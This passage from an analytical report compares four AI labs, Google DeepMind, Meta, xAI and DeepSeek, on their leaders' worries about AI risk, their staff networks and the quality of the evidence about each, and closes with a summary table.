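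In the two interviews, Liang talks about curiosity, open publication as a way to earn respect, and China contributing original research after years of following others. Existential risk is not a theme of either. The closest thing to a public warning came from Chen Deli, a senior researcher, who told a conference in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but worried about its effect on society, mainly through lost jobs. American researchers told Jasmine Sun something similar in private.

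DeepSeek's staff have had little contact with the Californian circle of forums, funders and shared houses. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. The staff are connected to each other through a few universities and the hedge fund, but there is no evidence that those ties are related to beliefs about AI's dangers.

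### The four labs compared

Hassabis, Legg and Musk all feared AI before they had a large company to protect, and their labs have gone in different directions. DeepMind's founders answered to Google. Musk has nobody above him, and he chose to move fast. So a founder's fear is a poor guide to how a lab will behave unless the founder also has control and thinks caution is the right response.

| Lab | Do the three groups exist? | Are the leaders worried? | Do personal ties matter? | Quality of the evidence |
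|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Partly; most commercial staff are elsewhere in Google | The founders were; little is known about Kavukcuoglu | At the founding; less under Google | Good on the founders, thinner on current staff |
| Meta | Research and product camps, without a worried core | Zuckerberg mostly about products and cost; the chief scientist signed the petition | Yes, ties to Zuckerberg | Good on executives, poor on TBD Lab |
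| xAI | Unclear; most of the founding group has gone | Musk says so, but former staff saw little caution | Yes, ties to Musk | Thin; mostly people who left |
| DeepSeek | Mainly researchers, at least until 2025 | Liang has rarely said so in public | Through universities and the hedge fund | Very thin; two interviews and a few former staff |
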